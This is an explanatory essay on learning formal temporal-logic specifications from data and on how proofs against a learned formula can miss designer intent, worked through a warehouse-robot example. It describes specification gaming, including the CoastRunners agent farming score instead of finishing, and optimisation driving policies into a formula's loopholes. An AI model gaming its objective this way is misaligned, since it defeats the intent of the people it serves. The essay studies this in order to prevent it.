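# Do formal specifications learned from data reintroduce the gap between formal rules and designer intent?

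## What is a formal specification, and how is one learned from data?

A formal specification is a statement of how a system should behave, written in a language with exact semantics, so that every behaviour either satisfies or violates it. Engineers have long used such specifications in communication systems, railways, aerospace and operating systems to prove properties of a design before anyone relies on it. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have applied the method to agents that learn their behaviour, chiefly robots and simulated vehicles. Such an agent follows a policy, a rule (often a neural network) that picks the next action based on what the agent has observed. Researchers aim to prove that the policy satisfies the specification.

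A proof of this kind covers the rule as written. That rule can differ from the designer intent, which is what the people responsible for a system want it to do and avoid, whether or not anyone has written it down. Traditionally, an expert in logic wrote the rule by hand. In newer work, an algorithm or a trained model infers it from examples, demonstrations or text. The result is a learned specification, or learned formula, denoted φ̂. The formula that would capture the intent exactly, if one exists, is denoted φ*. An agent can obey φ̂ perfectly even when φ̂ differs from φ*.

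### Traces, propositions and temporal operators

A trace is a step-by-step record of one run of a system. For a robot, the raw record holds positions, speeds and camera images. Formulas are instead written in terms of propositions, which are yes-or-no facts such as "a person is near" or "the robot is slow". A labelling function decides which propositions hold at each step. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, write this function as L : S → 2^AP. It takes a state from the set S of all states and returns the subset of the atomic propositions AP that are true there. A run through states s₀, s₁, s₂, … becomes the sequence L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …, and the formula applies only to that sequence. Some labelling functions just compare a speed with a threshold. Others are trained classifiers, such as a detector of people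 in camera images, and these make mistakes.

Temporal logic takes the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→) and adds operators for order and time. The most common version, linear temporal logic or LTL, dates from 1977. Four of its operators do nearly all the work:

- G p ("globally"): p holds now and at every later step.
- F p ("finally"): p holds now or at some later step.
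- X p ("next"): p holds at the next step.
- p U q ("until"): q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

Operators can be nested, as in G(order → F delivered), which requires that a delivery eventually follows every order, and G F charger, which requires the robot to keep returning to its charger forever. "p → q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so G(person → slow) places no constraint on the robot at steps where no person is near.

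LTL traditionally describes infinite traces, but recordings are finite. Researchers who work with recordings therefore adjust the semantics slightly. For example, X p is false at the last step because there is no next step. Even with this adjustment, a finite recording cannot directly show that something will hold forever. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds numbers and time intervals to LTL, so a formula can require a robot to stay below half a metre per second for the next five seconds.

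### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system satisfies its specification, while validation means checking that the specification says what its designers meant. (Usage varies. Manganaris and colleagues use "validation" for tests that search for a violation but can't prove that none exists.) A computer can do verification because it compares a formula with a model of the system. Validation requires a person at some point, because it compares the formula with an intention, and that person may not be able to read temporal logic. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, regard it as a central difficulty of their subject that practitioners without training in formal methods struggle to tell whether a valid LTL formula matches the requirement.

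Once engineers have a formula, they usually apply it to an agent in one of three ways. One is to verify a finished policy by model checking, which explores every possible execution of a discrete model of the agent and its surroundings. Model checking either confirms that every execution satisfies the formula or produces a counterexample, a concrete trace that violates it. It gives the strongest assurance available, but it scales badly. Manganaris and colleagues call the assumption of a faithful discrete model "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases", and such models tend to become extremely large. Methods that work on larger systems support only narrower kinds of formula.

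Engineers can also use a formula to shape the policy from the start. Synthesis constructs a controller that satisfies the formula by design. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Engineers translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the labels step by step and tracks progress, and reward the agent when the automaton reaches an accepting state. This encourages the agent to satisfy the formula but guarantees little. For all but the simplest LTL objectives, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal performance after a finite number of interactions with the environment.

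The remaining option, shielding, leaves the policy unchanged and blocks its bad actions at the moment of decision. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) compute a risk for every action in every state, which is the probability that the run will violate the safety formula even if the agent then acts as safely as it can. The shield either hides risky actions from the agent or replaces a risky choice with a safe one. In one of their code examples, the limit is a 5 per cent chance of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. If no available action meets the limit, the shield that hides actions allows the least risky ones. *Follow the STARs* (2025), a paper on shields for learned policies, describes the ideal as minimal interference, meaning that the shield intervenes only if the run would otherwise violate the specification.

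In all of this, the formula is an input, so a shield built from a wrong formula will enforce the wrong rule as reliably as it would enforce the right one.

### Specification gaming

One reason engineers wanted explicit formulas for learning agents was specification gaming, which means meeting the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Agents trained on numerical rewards have done this repeatedly. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described the best-known case, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its reward was the game's score, which rises when the boat hits targets along the course and does not directly measure progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but on average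 the agent scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

The formula F finished would have excluded this behaviour, because every run spent circling the lagoon violates it. Manganaris and colleagues expect formal methods in general to make systems conform more closely to intended behaviour than reward functions or demonstrations do, and to leave less room for exploitation. But somebody has to supply the formula, and for most real tasks the right one is much longer than F finished.

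### Why people learn formulas, and from what

Writing specifications by hand is slow, and experts get them wrong. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) calls the work tedious and error-prone, and notes that many in the field regard the shortage of usable specifications as a major bottleneck. Newcomb and Ochoa report that the expertise is scarce and that each formula takes several rounds of clarification with the people who want the system, so many organisations skip formal analysis or reserve it for a few requirements that justify the cost. Even in safety-critical fields, many systems have no formal requirements until a late testing phase, according to *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). Any verdict on learned formulas should consider that the realistic alternative is often a flawed handwritten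 formula or no formula at all.

The cleanest data are traces labelled good or bad. A formula is consistent with such a sample if every good trace satisfies it and every bad trace violates it. The standard task is to find the smallest consistent formula, where size is the number of distinct subformulas. Without the size condition the problem is trivial, because a formula can always list the steps at which the good traces differ from the bad without capturing any pattern. One family of methods uses a logic solver to check whether a consistent formula of size 1 exists, then size 2, and so on until it finds one. Neider and Roy give a small example from Scarlet, a tool that searches for common temporal patterns instead. The propositions p, p, q, p, r, p hold in turn in the good trace, and p, p, r, p, q in the bad one. Scarlet extracts F(q ∧ F r), meaning that q happens at some point and r happens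 then or later. If some labels may be wrong, learners minimise the share of misclassified traces. Bad traces may also be missing, because recording one with a car or a medical device could hurt somebody.

Expert demonstrations come without labels, so the learner has to work out which task the expert was performing. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent on an 8-by-8 grid that slips into water and makes a detour to a drying tile before heading towards a recharging point. The detour would be surprising if the task were only to recharge and avoid lava. The paper's algorithm measures this surprise as −ln of the probability that a mostly competent agent pursuing a candidate task would produce the demonstrations, and looks for a task that makes the sum of this number and the task's description length small. It repeatedly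 guesses that some path the expert did not take would have counted as a failure (or a success), and searches for a simple task that agrees with the guesses. From one or two demonstrations, the algorithm recovered the rule that an agent that enters water must visit a drying tile before recharging, though the tasks it inferred still differed from the true one in other ways. These tasks were automata rather than LTL formulas, but the inference problem is the same.

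The third source is ordinary language. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), a paper on formalising requirements, describes three generations of translators: classifiers that matched a sentence to a fixed library of patterns, then language models fine-tuned on pairs of sentences and formulas, and now large general-purpose language models. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*: the instruction "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2" becomes F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2. They count a translation as correct only if it is logically equivalent to a reference formula. They tested their own translator, which is small enough to run on a robot, alongside two large cloud models.

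| Share of correct translations | Robot instructions (678) | Nested formulas (1,992) | Mine-rover commands (599) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (one run) | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (one run) | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Compact local translator (mean of three runs) | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |

So even the strongest models tested got about a quarter of the nested formulas wrong. The compact translator can only produce well-formed formulas, so it makes no syntax errors, but its formulas can still have the wrong meaning.

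Requirements from real software documents are messier than robot commands. Newcomb and Ochoa gave 15 of them to six somewhat older models, five times each, and judged the 450 resulting formulas by hand. First-attempt success ranged from 63 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 83 per cent for GPT-5.2, though the sample is small. One requirement allowed manual override except under two named conditions, and only 17 per cent of first attempts at it across the six models were correct. GPT-5 mini produced a plausible formula of the form G((mode ∧ ¬condition1 ∧ ¬condition2) → X override). When either condition holds, the left side of the arrow is false, so the formula is satisfied whatever happens next. A system that permits override in exactly the forbidden cases would therefore pass verification.

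### A delivery robot

The same trouble can arise even when nobody misreads a sentence. Suppose the designers of a warehouse delivery robot want it to be slow whenever a person is near. The intended formula φ* is G(person → slow), but they do not write it down. Instead, they have a skilled operator drive the robot through 20 demonstrations and let an algorithm infer the rule from these, using the propositions person, bay and slow.

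In these 20 demonstrations, people appear only in the loading bay, and the operator always drives slowly there, even when the bay is empty. G(person → slow) and G(bay → slow) are therefore both true of every trace. The two formulas are the same size, so a preference for small formulas doesn't help choose between them. The recordings don't help either, because the robot never drives fast through an empty bay. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of demonstrations, because when two tasks lead to very similar behaviour in the expert's environment, only strong prior assumptions or outside information can distinguish them.

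Suppose the algorithm returns G(bay → slow), and a model checker proves that the robot satisfies it in every possible run. The proof is correct, but it doesn't justify calling the robot provably safe, because the formula still allows full speed when a person steps into a corridor outside the bay.

The explicit formula may give real assurance, because people can now read, question and test a rule that was previously implicit in the data. Alternatively, the gap between the rule and the designer's intent may only have moved to the learning step, which the proof does not cover.

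## What does a proof against a learned formula establish?

The model checker's result about the warehouse robot amounts to this: in a given model of the warehouse, with a given labelling function, the robot's policy satisfies G(bay → slow). For the general case, write M for the model, L for the labelling function, π for the policy and P_π for the probabilities of the traces that the policy produces. The proof establishes that

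P_π(φ̂ holds) ≥ 1 − α, calculated in M, with labels from L.

A proof that covers every possible run gives α = 0, and probabilistic methods give a small positive α. The calculation takes M, L and φ̂ as inputs and does not test them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety guarantee in the same relative way, with a verifier certifying that an AI system satisfies a specification with respect to a world model.

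### How each input can be wrong

Suppose the model predicts that the robot reaches a slow speed one step after it brakes. An empty robot does, but a robot carrying a full pallet takes three steps. The loaded robot then enters the bay too fast and violates G(bay → slow), even though the proof about the model is correct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse delivery agent that trained mostly in the main corridor and discovers a rarely visited shortcut. Its learned world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data contained none of the forklifts that use it. The policy inside the model can also differ from the one on the robot. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), verifiers that are sound for a neural network's full-precision output may miss outputs that the same network produces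 on its deployment hardware, where rounding differs.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, measured how quickly such a guarantee can lose its value. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to come within 2 units of a waypoint in 100 steps without hitting a barricade, using only noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. The researchers built a deliberately cautious model from samples of the noise, and a model checker calculated that the chance of success was at least 58 per cent. The actual success rate was 100 per cent. When the researchers biased the estimates without changing the policy or the formula, the success rate dropped to 50.5 per cent at a shift of 2.45 and to 2.5 per cent at a shift of 3.00.

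The 58 per cent bound still held for the old environment. Peper and colleagues therefore add a separate check, which uses fresh runs to estimate the probability that the new environment still lies within the model. The estimate was 65 to 78 per cent for the unchanged environment and zero for all ten shifted ones. This separates the two cases cleanly, but they left out shifts between 0 and 2.45, which they could not classify. Their overall figure is also a median across states, so it can be high even when the model fails in many of them.

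Labels can also be wrong in ways that are harder to notice. Suppose the warehouse managers move the loading bay ten metres and nobody updates the map the software uses to compute "bay". The robot now drives through the new bay at full speed, but "bay" is false at every step, so the recorded labels satisfy G(bay → slow).

Finally, the formula may be wrong even when the model and labels are accurate, as when a person steps into the corridor. Engineers can detect a bad model by comparing its predictions with what happened, and a bad label by looking at the camera image. To detect a bad formula, they have to compare it with the designer's intent, which is usually not recorded.

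### From the learned formula to the intent

Assurance about φ̂ carries over to φ* under a condition that is easy to derive. Let B be the set of false accepts, meaning the traces that φ̂ allows and φ* forbids. Any trace that violates φ* either violates φ̂ as well or belongs to B. The probability of a violation is therefore no more than the sum of the two:

P_π(φ* violated) ≤ P_π(φ̂ violated) + P_π(B) ≤ α + P_π(B).

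If the model is also inaccurate, with an error of at most η in the probability of any set of traces, the bound becomes α + η + P_π(B), where P_π(B) is now measured in the real warehouse. In the rest of this section, η is zero. Verification can reduce α as far as computing power allows, but it doesn't change P_π(B).

The formula G(bay → slow) makes two kinds of error. It accepts driving fast past a person in the corridor (a false accept), and it rejects driving fast through an empty bay, which the designers would have allowed (a false reject). False rejects do not appear in the bound, but they make the robot less useful, because it drives slowly through empty bays and delivers late. If the only route to a customer crosses the bay and the deadline is tight, no policy can satisfy both the formula and the deadline. A synthesis tool will then report failure, so somebody learns of the problem,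 whereas a false accept can go unnoticed until a person walks into the corridor.

False rejects can still cause harm indirectly, because ruling out good traces can push the policy towards bad ones that φ̂ allows. For example, if the robot must move very slowly through the bay, the policy may favour the corridors, where φ̂ sets no speed limit.

### When the policy leaves the data

Learning doesn't directly control P_π(B), the quantity that matters. Many of the algorithms that Neider and Roy survey are guaranteed to find a smallest consistent formula whenever one exists, but this guarantee covers only the sample. At best, statistics can extend it to new traces from the same source. Let D be the distribution of traces that produced the data, here the operator's driving in the warehouse during the recording period. With enough examples (the next section discusses how many), one can hope to show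 that P_D(B) ≤ ε.

But the policy has its own distribution. To get from D to π, suppose that no trace is more than c times likelier under the policy than under D. Adding up the probabilities of all the traces in B gives

P_π(B) = Σ P_π(τ) ≤ c · Σ P_D(τ) = c · P_D(B) ≤ cε, with both sums over the traces τ in B,

so the probability of violating φ* is at most α + cε.

Suppose the proof is flawless (α = 0) and the formula wrongly accepts only 1 per cent of the traces in the operator's distribution (ε = 0.01). If c = 20, the bound is 0.2, so up to one run in five may violate the designer intent even though the policy provably never breaks the formula. At c = 100 the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. These are worst cases. The rate reaches 0.2 only if the policy makes the false accepts, as a group, 20 times more common than the operator did. A policy that differs from the operator on other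 traces could leave P_π(B) at 1 per cent or lower.

A value of 20 for c is modest. If the robot and the operator work in the same warehouse, its responses to any given action have the same probabilities for both. Those probabilities cancel out, so the ratio for a whole trace is the product of the ratios for the individual choices. If the robot is 10 per cent likelier than the operator to make each of 50 choices, the trace becomes about 117 times likelier (1.1⁵⁰). If the robot always takes an action that the operator took half the time, the ratio reaches 1,024 after ten such choices. The bound is somewhat easier to meet because formulas depend only on labels. It has to hold only for sequences of labels, so a robot that takes a slightly different line down the corridor does not raise c.

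No finite c exists once the policy produces traces that never occur under D, as the warehouse robot's policy does. If the 20 demonstrations were typical, the operator's driving contained no false accepts, so P_D(B) is exactly zero and G(bay → slow) is perfect when measured on D. But the trained robot can pass a person in the corridor at full speed. This has positive probability under the policy and zero probability under D, so the bound does not limit how often it happens.

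Engineers can restore c to 1 by collecting traces from the trained policy and having people judge them against the intent. The result holds only for that policy, so retraining requires new traces and new judgements.

### Why optimisation raises c

Some drift away from D would happen anyway. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers becoming more aggressive around autonomous vehicles as they get used to them, which would undermine a safety estimate based on earlier driving. They argue that developers should assume the distribution will shift, partly because using powerful AI will create new situations.

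Optimisation also shifts behaviour towards the false accepts that increase reward. Training looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy φ̂. Suppose the robot gets more reward for faster deliveries. Where φ* requires slow driving and φ̂ doesn't, the robot can save time by driving faster, and training will find that policy if it explores enough. This requires no intent to cheat, and *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) reported that simple agents tend to exploit errors in their own recognition of propositions.

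The argument applies only if the agent can earn more reward by violating the intended formula than by satisfying it. If the false accepts were all slow, roundabout traces, optimisation would make them rarer, and the formula's mistakes would matter less after training than before. Engineers can also limit c by keeping the policy close to the operator's behaviour, but they then lose much of the improvement they wanted from training.

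Delgrange's forklift example shows the same mechanism acting on the model. The shortcut attracts the agent because the model predicts a high reward and no danger, and it predicts no danger because hardly anyone went there. As the policy improves, it leaves the region where the estimates of the model's error were valid. Delgrange proposes that a verifier mark such a route as uncertified until the agent has data about it. For formulas, one could similarly certify a policy only on label sequences that resemble the demonstrations, but that would rule out the corridor until somebody had shown the robot how to behave there.

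### When "person" is a neural network

Even if the designers write exactly the right formula, G(person → slow), they still depend on a trained classifier L̂ to report when a person is near. A false accept is now a trace that satisfies the formula under L̂'s labels but violates it under the true labels L*. The rest of the derivation is unchanged. If the classifier misses a worker crouching behind a pallet, the robot may pass at full speed, and that trace belongs to B even though φ̂ = φ*.

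The idea of proving things about such rules goes back to *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* by Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022). They consider the rule that a self-driving car must slow down when a stop sign appears. No one can describe every stop sign in terms of pixels, so they train a second network g to recognise stop signs and put it inside the specification. For an image x and a driving network f, the rule is that if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate". A solver translates both networks into arithmetic constraints and either proves the rule for all images or returns an image that breaks it.

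The result is a proof about how two networks are related. It is also a proof about stop signs only if g identifies them correctly. If g and f both fail on signs covered in snow, the rule holds for every such image, because it requires nothing of f when g outputs "no". Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid such systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators might one day supply reference networks. Both ideas make shared errors less likely, but neither shows how often g is wrong.

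In Xie and colleagues' experiments with small networks, one property required f to output a given class whenever g detected it. The solver proved this for every network trained on German traffic signs, which they attribute to the low resolution of the images (16 by 16 pixels). For handwritten digits, it found a counterexample in every case except one that ran out of time. They also tried a rule that applies only to inputs resembling the training data, as measured by an autoencoder (a network that learns to reconstruct typical images and does badly on unusual ones). The counterexamples then looked like digits instead of noise, which makes debugging much easier. But the proof doesn't cover inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, so the dependence on D is now explicit in the specification.

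Temporal formulas are harder to check reliably because the labels have to be right at many steps in a row. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, argue that labelling functions are necessarily noisy in realistic settings and warn against treating repeated errors as independent. In their running example, a mining robot cannot reliably tell gold from pyrite, and it assigns a 60 per cent chance of gold to a cell that holds only pyrite. If it digs there five times and treats each dig as an independent chance, it will be about 99 per cent confident that it has gold (1 − 0.4⁵). In the warehouse, suppose a person detector misses one frame in a hundred. Ten misses in a row would almost never happen if the errors were independent, but if the detector misses a worker because they are crouching, they are still crouching in the tenth frame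 and the detector is likely to miss them again.

Errors also add up across propositions. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) gives a lower bound on the confidence in a state's whole label, which includes a factor of 1 − δ for each proposition that does not hold in that state. With δ = 0.01 and 20 such propositions, these factors multiply to 82 per cent. A union bound, which does not assume independence, gives 80 per cent. Adding propositions lets designers say more precisely what they mean, but it also gives the labelling function more chances to be wrong.

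Designers can partly choose which way a classifier errs. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer and, before each action that changes something, queries a vision-language model about whether the action should run now. The system blocks the action if the probability of "no" reaches a threshold θ. Lowering θ causes more wrong blocks and fewer wrong passes. The classifier for "person" has a similar threshold, and a cautious designer would set it so that the robot sometimes brakes for a coat on a hook. But the setting depends on calibration data, so the problem of c applies to it too.

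Some recent methods constrain the perception network even less. In *Time to Reason* (2026), the network assigns each proposition a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and the formula combines these into a verdict. Training corrects the network according to whether the verdict was right, so people do not have to label every proposition at every step. But correct verdicts do not show that "person" means person, because the network could have learned any signal that gives the right verdicts on the training data, including "bay". *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) learns both the propositions and the task structure from raw experience. The proof then has two learned inputs, and a learned proposition may have no name that a person could check it against. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) instead defines propositions directly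 on embeddings, the internal vectors that a perception network computes from an image, partly because extra perception modules can add brittleness and calibration errors. It still calls writing formal specifications over learned representations an open challenge.

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most encouraging evidence. They trained a classifier for each proposition on a fixed set of labelled recordings, gave the agent a correct formal task, and trained it on rewards computed from the classifiers' labels. They scored the agent using the true labels. On a gridworld task that involved visiting objects in order while avoiding triangles, it achieved the maximum score. In a simulated robot domain, the agent learned to pick up three boxes in turn, although no recording involved more than one box. For comparison, they trained a single network to predict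 the reward for whole tasks. In the robot domain, a policy trained on those predictions achieved a high predicted reward but scored near zero under the true labels.

So the approach can still work when c is infinite for whole traces. The three-box trace never occurred in the data, but each of its states resembled one that had, and the classifiers only had to judge individual states. The task structure, which was correct by construction, determined how those judgments combined over the trace. This works only if the formula is right and the individual states stay familiar. The experiment was also a simulation with clean labels, and on one robot task the agent reached only 0.61 out of 1. The paper lists ambiguity in the propositions as a remaining concern.

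### Compared with a formula written by hand

A handwritten formula has false accepts too. An engineer who writes G(person → slow) may define "near" as two metres when a loaded robot needs three to stop, or forget that a forklift has a driver. The bound α + P_π(B) applies unchanged to such a formula, and optimisation will find its gaps in the same way. The engineer also relies on the same model and, if the system uses cameras, on the same kind of classifier.

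A handwritten formula comes with no ε, because the engineer did not derive it from a sample, and its error rate is typically unknown unless somebody tests it. Learning does supply an ε, but this is a smaller advantage than it may seem, because anyone with fresh traces that people have judged good or bad can estimate P_D(B) for any fixed formula, handwritten or learned. They still need c in addition to that estimate.

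Learning adds some errors of its own, because faulty labels corrupt the recordings from which the algorithm infers the formula, in addition to doing damage when the robot runs. To deal with this, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, consider for each recorded trace a group of similar traces that might be what really happened, and require the formula to fit at least one trace in each group. Their formulas came closer to the true ones than those of existing methods, but someone still has to decide how unreliable the recordings are.

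The larger difference is where the mistakes lie. The engineer knows that robots slow down because of people, which applies in the corridor even if she has never seen anyone there. The algorithm learns only from the recordings, so its false accepts tend to lie outside D, where a trained policy is likely to go. But recordings can contain cases that no engineer would have thought of, and the algorithm takes those into account.

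There are few direct comparisons. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac (2026) learned reward machines, which are automata that give rewards as a task progresses, from noisy labels. Agents trained with them performed about as well as agents with handcrafted machines. Parac's method alternates between learning the machine and improving the policy, so the data reflect the agent's current behaviour and c should stay small. A designer who learns a formula once from an operator's recordings and then optimises a policy against it does not update the data this way, so c may grow.

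## Why can a formula fit every example and still be wrong?

Good examples can reveal only false rejects, where φ̂ rejects a trace that the designers call good. Detecting a false accept requires a bad example, and an operator who records 20 careful deliveries supplies none. These recordings provide evidence against formulas that are too strict but not against those that are too lenient, which are the ones that endanger the person in the corridor.

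### The formula "true"

The most lenient formula is "true", which every trace satisfies. It has size 1, so no consistent formula is smaller. As Neider and Roy point out, a learner that looks for the smallest formula consistent with a set of good traces will return "true", however many traces it receives. A proof that a policy satisfies "true" is worthless because every policy satisfies it. More generally, if a formula fits all the good traces, every weaker formula fits them too, so good traces alone never force a learner to move from a lenient formula to a stricter one.

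*Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) traces the difficulty to a theorem that Gold published in 1967. The theorem implies that no algorithm is guaranteed to settle on the right LTL formula from good traces alone, even if new ones keep arriving forever. For example, a hundred different good traces fit both a rule that allows only those hundred and a rule that allows infinitely many more. If the wide rule is true, a learner that always guesses a rule allowing only the traces seen so far will never settle, because it must change its guess whenever a different trace arrives. If the learner switches to the wide rule when the narrow one is true, no good trace will ever contradict its guess.

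Good traces are more informative if they are a random sample. *TeLEx*, by Jha, Tiwari and colleagues, cites later proofs that a learner can then identify the right language in the limit with probability one. A behavior's absence becomes evidence that the rule forbids it, because a long enough random sample would eventually contain everything the rule allows. But this requires a demonstrator who eventually does everything that is permitted. The warehouse operator never drives fast through an empty bay, although the designers would have no objection.

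Anyone who learns from good traces alone therefore has to add an assumption that does the work of the missing bad ones.

### Searching for the strictest formula

Roy and colleagues' assumption is that the designers forbid as much as the recordings permit. Their learner receives a set of good traces and a size limit n, and looks for a formula that meets three conditions:

- Every good trace satisfies it.
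- Its size is at most n.
- No other formula that meets the first two conditions is strictly stronger, meaning that it allows only some of the same traces and no others.

To learn an automaton, Roy and colleagues start with one that accepts every trace. A logic solver then searches for another that still accepts all the good traces and respects the limit, but accepts strictly fewer traces overall. They repeat this until the solver proves that no such automaton exists. Comparing two LTL formulas this way is harder, so the LTL algorithms also generate artificial bad traces to guide the search.

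Without the size limit, the strictest description of 20 recordings is a list of those 20 recordings, which forbids every other run. The limit forces the learner to generalise, and the user has to decide how much by choosing the limit, n. More than one formula may also qualify as strictest, because two formulas can each allow runs that the other forbids. The algorithm returns only one of them.

This happens in the warehouse. G(bay → slow) and G(person → slow) both have size 4 and neither implies the other, so the third condition doesn't settle which to prefer. With n = 7 the search can reach G((person → bay) ∧ (bay → slow)), which fits all 20 recordings and implies both shorter formulas. It has no false accepts, because the robot drives slowly near every person in any run that satisfies it. But it also requires people to stay in the loading bay, which the robot can't control. Once somebody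 walks into the corridor, the run violates the formula whatever the robot does. If the model of the warehouse includes people in corridors, the model checker will report this violation and somebody will look into it. If the model puts people only in the bay, as in the recordings, the proof will succeed.

There is a general reason for the absence of false accepts here. Suppose that φ* belongs to the language the learner searches, and that the learner uses "and" to join all the formulas that fit the good traces. Since φ* is one of those formulas, the joined formula implies φ*. The joined formula therefore has no false accepts under any policy, however far the policy strays from the recordings. Valiant proved that some simple classes of non-temporal formula are learnable from positive examples alone, as Jha and colleagues note. With temporal formulas and a size limit, the guarantee fails because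 the joined formula is usually longer than the limit allows. The joined formula also tends to forbid a great deal and may be impossible to satisfy.

### Tight thresholds

Formulas in signal temporal logic contain numbers, which can make them more or less lenient. Researchers often score how well a trace satisfies a formula by its robustness, which is roughly how far the trace is from violating the formula. The robustness of x ≥ α is x − α, and the robustness of "always x ≥ α" is the smallest value of x − α along the trace. A learner that maximises robustness over good traces will therefore pick the loosest numbers it can.

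Jha and colleagues illustrate this with a car that slows down in a turn. The user supplies the template "if the steering angle is at least 0.2, the speed drops to α or below within 6 seconds", and the learner fills in α. The recorded car slows to 8, so α = 8 gives a robustness of 0, α = 10 gives 2, and α = 1,000 gives 992. Maximizing robustness therefore leads the learner to a formula that requires practically nothing.

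Their tool, TeLEx, looks for tight formulas instead. A formula is ε-tight if every trace satisfies it but changing its numbers by at most ε can make at least one trace fail. To find such numbers, TeLEx converts the robustness r of each inequality into the score

1/(r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r), with β ≥ 1.

The score is negative when the trace violates the inequality, peaks when the trace satisfies it by a small margin, and falls towards zero as the formula gets looser. A larger β makes the margin at the peak smaller (about 0.24 at β = 10 and 0.15 at β = 20). The score is smooth, so standard gradient methods can maximise it.

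This method uses no bad examples and instead assumes that the demonstrator went up to the limit of what is allowed. Suppose the designers would accept speeds up to 0.5 metres per second near people, and the fastest speed in the recordings is 0.43. The learned limit will be about 0.43, which is too strict but safe. But the most extreme recording alone sets the limit, so if the operator once passed somebody at 0.8 and nobody removed that trace, the learned limit rises to about 0.8 for every future run.

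A template with two open numbers leaves more room for error than a template with one. If the user of the car template also leaves the time limit open, the same recording fits both "down to 8 within 6 seconds" and "down to 10 within 4 seconds". Both formulas are tight, and neither implies the other. A scoring function can pick one, but nothing in the recording justifies that choice.

The template can also rule out the right formula. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) describes a trial of TeLEx on 20 trajectories past an obstacle in a corridor, ten on each side of it. The researchers tried three templates. The first bounds only one coordinate, the second keeps the robot inside a box for the whole run, and the third uses one box and then another. None of them can express "avoid the obstacle", whatever numbers are chosen, because a box that contains paths on both sides of an obstacle also contains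 at least part of the obstacle. A robot can therefore crash into the obstacle and still satisfy a formula that tightly fits all 20 trajectories.

### Demonstrators with a reason for every detour

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, doubt that tightness is the most informative measure when a demonstrator is pursuing a goal. Somebody who wants to deliver a drink has no reason to explore the limits of what is allowed. They assume instead that the demonstrator satisfies the formula while approximately minimising some quantity, such as path length. This lets them infer bad examples from good ones. If the demonstrator could have taken a much shorter path but did not, that path probably violates the formula.

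For the continuous part of a movement, Chou and colleagues use the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at any local optimum of a well-behaved constrained problem. If a robot arm could shorten its path by moving left but does not, a constraint must be blocking it, and the path must be touching that constraint's boundary. The learner searches for regions that make every demonstration satisfy the KKT conditions, or come close to satisfying them if the demonstrator is only roughly optimal. Under mild assumptions, the full method returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations, if one exists. It requires the number of propositions and the general form of the cost function as inputs.

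Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, ask less of the demonstrator, who only has to satisfy the formula at least as often as somebody acting at random. Let a be the share of the m demonstrations that satisfy a candidate formula and b the share of random runs that satisfy it. The candidate's score is

exp(m · D(a, b)) if a ≥ b, and zero otherwise,

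where D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far the demonstrator's success rate is from chance. The condition a ≥ b is necessary because a formula and its negation would otherwise get the same score.

The formula "true" gets a score of only 1, the lowest possible without being ruled out, because every demonstration and every random run satisfies it, so a = b = 1 and D is zero. If every demonstration satisfies the candidate, the score simplifies to (1/b)^m. After 20 demonstrations, a formula that half of all random runs satisfy scores about a million, and one that a tenth of them satisfy scores 10²⁰. If the demonstrators always satisfy a formula that is rarely satisfied by accident, it is probably what they were trying to do.

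### Confounded formulas

The assumptions about demonstrators rule out the formula "true", but in the warehouse they also favour the wrong formula. The operator drives slowly through the bay even when it is empty. This delay is necessary under G(bay → slow) but pointless under G(person → slow). A learner that assumes near-optimality, and therefore a good reason for every delay, will choose G(bay → slow), although the operator may have slowed down out of habit or because the floor was wet.

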